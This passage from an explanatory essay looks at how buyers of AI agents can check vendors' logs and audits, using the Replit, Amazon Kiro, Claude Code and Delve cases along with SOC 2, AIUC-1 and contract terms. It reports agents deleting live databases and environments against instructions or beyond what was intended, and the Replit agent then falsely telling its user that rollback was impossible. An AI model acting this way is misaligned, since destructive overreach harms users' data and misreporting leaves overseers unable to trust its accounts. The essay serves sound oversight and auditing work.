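It would be better for the vendor to rent the machine from a cloud company with no stake in the dispute. The cloud company would control physical access, and the enclave would prevent the company's staff from reading or changing the log. A standard attestation identifies the chip but not its location, so the retailer would also need the cloud company to confirm that the chip was one of its own. The vendor could still switch the machine off, but if the bank accepted only payment orders signed inside the enclave, doing so would also stop the agent's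 payments.

Developers that own their data centres, such as Google, would have to put at least the gateway on another company's machines. This would be much easier than moving the model, because a gateway only passes messages and doesn't need a GPU. These developers would also have to block every other route from their agents to the outside world, and an outsider would have to test that those routes were blocked.

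## What buyers of agents are shown

Secure hardware can produce strong evidence, but buyers seldom see it. Brian Kuan's *halo-record* says that in a buyer's security review, vendors rely on a certificate meant for conventional software, an expensive new audit standard or their own logs. Buyers also hear about failures from customers and journalists, and vendors have a commercial reason to dispute those accounts.

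### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin's company during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had told the agent to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025).

The agent then misreported the damage. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version. He found that the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback included "any database changes." A customer could therefore have checked the agent's claim, but one who believed it might have given up on the data.

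Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X within two days. He called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent only makes plans.

That was a good response, but Replit could not have hidden the failure, because Lemkin had seen his data disappear and posted screenshots. The response doesn't show how the company would handle a failure that only its own staff could see. A buyer can judge the fix more easily, by filling a live database with dummy data and checking whether an agent in the development environment can still delete it.

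### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) linked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment."

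Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had asked about the interruption.

The two sides also disagreed about an earlier outage, which three employees linked to another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that it affected AWS.

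Both accounts of the December interruption could be true. A badly configured role can let an agent delete an environment, and the agent can still be wrong to do it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case where the user, Alexey Grigorev, accepted much of the blame. He had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then mistook his live website for duplicates and deleted it, along with years of course data. A buyer needs to know about both the user's mistake and the agent's.

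To settle the Kiro dispute, an outsider would need the engineers' instructions, Kiro's transcript, the role's permissions at the time and any approval a person gave. To test Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the problem, they would also need to know how often people with the same permissions had deleted a live environment. AWS wrote an internal report but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon ran the agent, the cloud and the affected service, so no outside customer had a second record of what the agent did.

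According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions, and nobody had to review their changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The new requirement fits Amazon's explanation that access controls had failed, but it also suggests that the agent should not have worked unsupervised.

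Amazon had a reason to prefer the term "user error" because it sells Kiro and told the Financial Times that customer numbers were growing strongly. Some employees who spoke to the newspaper had doubts about AI tools, which Amazon was pressing 80% of its developers to use every week. These motives do not establish which side was right.

A similar dispute followed in March, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, yet Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI."

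A buyer could reasonably count that incident as an AI failure, so a vendor's count depends on how the vendor defines failure. The deletion may simply have corrected a mistake in a draft. Amazon's version history and incident records could show whether it did, but outsiders can't see them.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Business buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's assessment of how a company protects its systems and data. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*, describes billboards that the compliance company Scytale put up during New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups that a potential customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have. The article is promotional, but it shows that sellers see the report as something they need to close a deal.

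The vendor describes its own system and writes the controls, such as "an engineer approves every change to the agent's permissions." The controls must meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor then pays an accounting firm to design tests and give an opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitable on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

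Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose the retailer's vendor made 1,000 permission changes in the period and 20 of them lacked an engineer's approval. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 20. A clean result is some evidence that engineers usually approve changes, but it doesn't show that they always do.

The audit shows even less about how often the agent makes mistakes. The auditor checks whether people followed the vendor's procedures, such as having an engineer approve every change. A vendor can follow them all and still have an agent that regularly picks the wrong table. Vendors can add a category called processing integrity, which covers whether a system handles data completely and accurately. Even then, the auditor tests controls and doesn't measure an error rate.

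Measuring an agent's error rate would take far more work. If an auditor watched 25 randomly chosen tasks and saw no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 tasks without an error. The result would apply only to similar tasks and to that version of the agent, and the vendor might switch to a new model the next month.

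### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 has some value as long as the auditor does the tests. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits, of arranging reports without those tests. The writer claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have investigated with people from other clients (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers.

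| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply | What both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before they saw any evidence | Licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports | Customers received draft reports through Delve |
| Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | These were templates for customers to adapt | Delve supplied pre-written documents |
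| The audit firms approved whatever Delve sent them | The firms were independent and accredited | Delve gave customers access to a network of audit firms |
| Delve left a spreadsheet linking to clients' reports open to the public | An attacker posed as a customer and stole company data | Internal data got out |

Delve gave most of these replies in *Response to Misleading Claims*. In a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers for falling short of the company's standards. He wrote that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also called the posts part of a smear campaign that mixed invented claims with selected screenshots.

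The most persuasive evidence is in the leaked SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494. That could be innocent, because Delve's clients used standard controls and standard descriptions of them. The test results are harder to explain. According to all 259 Type II reports, the auditor could not test how the client deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period, and there had been no significant changes to key staff or their roles.

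If each client had a 90% chance of losing no customers in the period, and the clients' results were independent, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 700 billion. So if the leaked documents are genuine, somebody almost certainly copied those results instead of finding them by testing. Many of the documents were drafts that auditors could in theory have corrected later, but DeepDelver compared several with the final versions and found no changes to the text.

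Delve's point that compliance reports share a structure and language doesn't explain identical results. Even if the data was stolen, as Delve complains, that wouldn't make the documents false. But the documents don't show what Delve's managers or the auditors intended, or that every client had poor security. Delve's offer of re-audits doesn't settle these questions either, since an innocent company might make the same offer to reassure its customers.

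The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, but an investor's departure doesn't prove fraud. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, because they should show who tested each control, when, and on what records. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on assurances with no real testing behind them, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A retailer whose agent vendor supplied such an assurance report could ask the audit firm directly how it tested one or two controls.

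In August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compared the whole market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in the same industry and may gain from criticism of its cheaper rivals. An experiment in India provides better evidence about auditors' incentives.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

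Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied what happened when the factories no longer chose or paid the auditors.

Under the old system, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one could cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

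The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

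Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors were 80% less likely to do so under the new one. Factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports. The average cut was 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than the selection of more honest auditors, made the difference.

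Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. An engineer can recheck a factory audit by returning ten days later to measure the same chimney, but an auditor can't go back and watch a decision an agent made last December. Rechecking an audit of an agent would therefore require the original logs.

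Even so, buyers could copy much of the design. A group of retailers could pay into a fund that assigned auditors to their agent vendors and had someone else repeat a fifth of the work. Illinois's annual audits of AI developers could have the same problem if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, it combines independent audits with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. It therefore covers some of what SOC 2 leaves out, and Resilient Cyber describes its more than 50 requirements as a complement to SOC 2. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is one small company's commercial project.

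AIUC-1 probably does not require tamper-evident logs, though Kuan says it does. The version that myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces requires vendors to keep logs to help people investigate incidents. Recording activity and storing the logs are "core" parts of that requirement, but protection against tampering is "supplemental," something a vendor's controls "may include."

The usual evidence is also weak. A vendor can support its claim with documentation, such as a screenshot of its settings. A screenshot can show that append-only storage was on at the time, but not that the storage received every event or that the setting stayed on for the rest of the year.

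The AI Underwriting Company updates the standard every quarter, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*, so the details may have changed. AERF's *AIUC 1* (2026), a draft specification for agents' records, numbers log protection differently than myctrl.tools' version does. A buyer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate should ask which quarter's version it covers and whether the auditor tested the log's integrity.

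Insurers could push vendors further. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it accepts a bad log, so it has a better reason to check than an auditor the vendor pays. But Kuan, who hopes to sell a witness service, is the main source of evidence that insurers ask for tamper-evident logs. An IETF draft proposing a technical standard for recording agents' actions argues that insurers will need evidence they can verify without the operator's help, but it doesn't describe what insurers do now.

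A buyer should ask to read the vendor's insurance policy, since a certificate of insurance may not mention the policy's exclusions. A policy that excludes losses caused by AI would not help if the agent deleted the retailer's customer table. Disputes like Amazon's could also affect who pays, because the vendor's insurer would prefer to blame user error and the retailer's insurer would prefer to blame the agent. Before buying, the retailer should find out which records each insurer would want to see.

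### Whether checkable logs win sales

SOC 2 gives some support to Kuan's claim that checkable logs help vendors close deals, since buyers asked for SOC 2 reports and vendors paid for them. But vendors under pressure to sell can benefit more from getting a document quickly than from doing the work it describes. DeepDelver writes that Delve published a page listing a client's security measures before the client had done any of the work, and that the page helped the client win customers.

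A checkable log should be harder to fake, but it helps an honest vendor only if buyers check it. Kuan gives no sales figures. Comparing the sales of similar vendors with and without such logs would test his claim better.

Grossman's argument that buyers should distrust a seller who discloses nothing is weak while nearly all vendors lack such a log. The first vendor to provide one also takes a risk, since its log may reveal the kinds of failures that rivals' customers never hear about.

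### What a buyer can do alone

Buyers can act before the market changes. The retailer, for example, could run its own gateway between its database and the agent, and store the database password in the gateway so that the agent can't connect directly.

The retailer could then compare the gateway's record, which includes refused commands, with the vendor's log. If the gateway recorded 1,000 commands in a week and the vendor's log lists 990, of which 985 match, the vendor's log is missing 15. The retailer should check whether those were mostly refusals. The five commands that appear only in the vendor's log may mean that the agent found another way to reach the database. The retailer should look for them in the cloud company's records and replace any password the agent could have used. Some mismatches will be harmless faults, so it helps if each command has the same ID in both logs.

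The retailer can also test whether the vendor's log leaves out refusals. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for checking on someone paid to report, which is to secretly change something and see whether they report the change. The retailer could create a dummy table, protect it from deletion and ask the agent to delete it. If the refused deletion doesn't appear in the vendor's log, other refusals are probably missing too. The test works best if the table looks real enough that neither the agent nor the vendor treats it differently.

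A gateway can't record the model's reasoning or what the agent did for other customers. To see those records, the retailer needs access rights in its contract, which should also specify the log's format. According to an Internet-Draft from September, hosted by the IETF (2026), the EU's AI Act and the main AI management standards call for logs but don't specify a format.

Existing security standards offer some useful wording. HITRUST, whose security requirements are widely used in healthcare, lists what to log: the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the source of the request and the model version. FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, has a rule that nobody should be able to switch off a service's logs while the service keeps running.

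| Contract term | How the retailer could check it |
|---|---|
| The log includes HITRUST's details and every tool command, even refused ones | Compare it with the gateway's record and plant a refused command |
| The agent stops if its logging stops | Switch off logging in a test system |
| The vendor sends a copy of the log every day | See whether it arrives, and keep each copy to compare with later versions |
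| The vendor reports incidents and near misses within 72 hours of when it knew or should have known | Compare its notices with the gateway's record, though this covers only the retailer's own agent |
| An auditor chosen by the retailer may inspect the original records | Use the right at least once, before anything goes wrong |

The notice term should also cover failures at other customers that use the same version of the agent, with those customers' names removed. The retailer has no good way to check whether the vendor is reporting these failures, so the contract should penalize concealment, for example by letting the retailer cancel and recover a year's fees if it later learns that the vendor hid a relevant failure. This raises *E*, the vendor's loss from being found out, without increasing its loss from reporting honestly.

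A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and a large vendor may offer only its standard contract. The shop can still run a gateway, refuse the agent permission to delete live tables and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. Lemkin got his data back because an earlier version still existed, even though the agent had told him it didn't.
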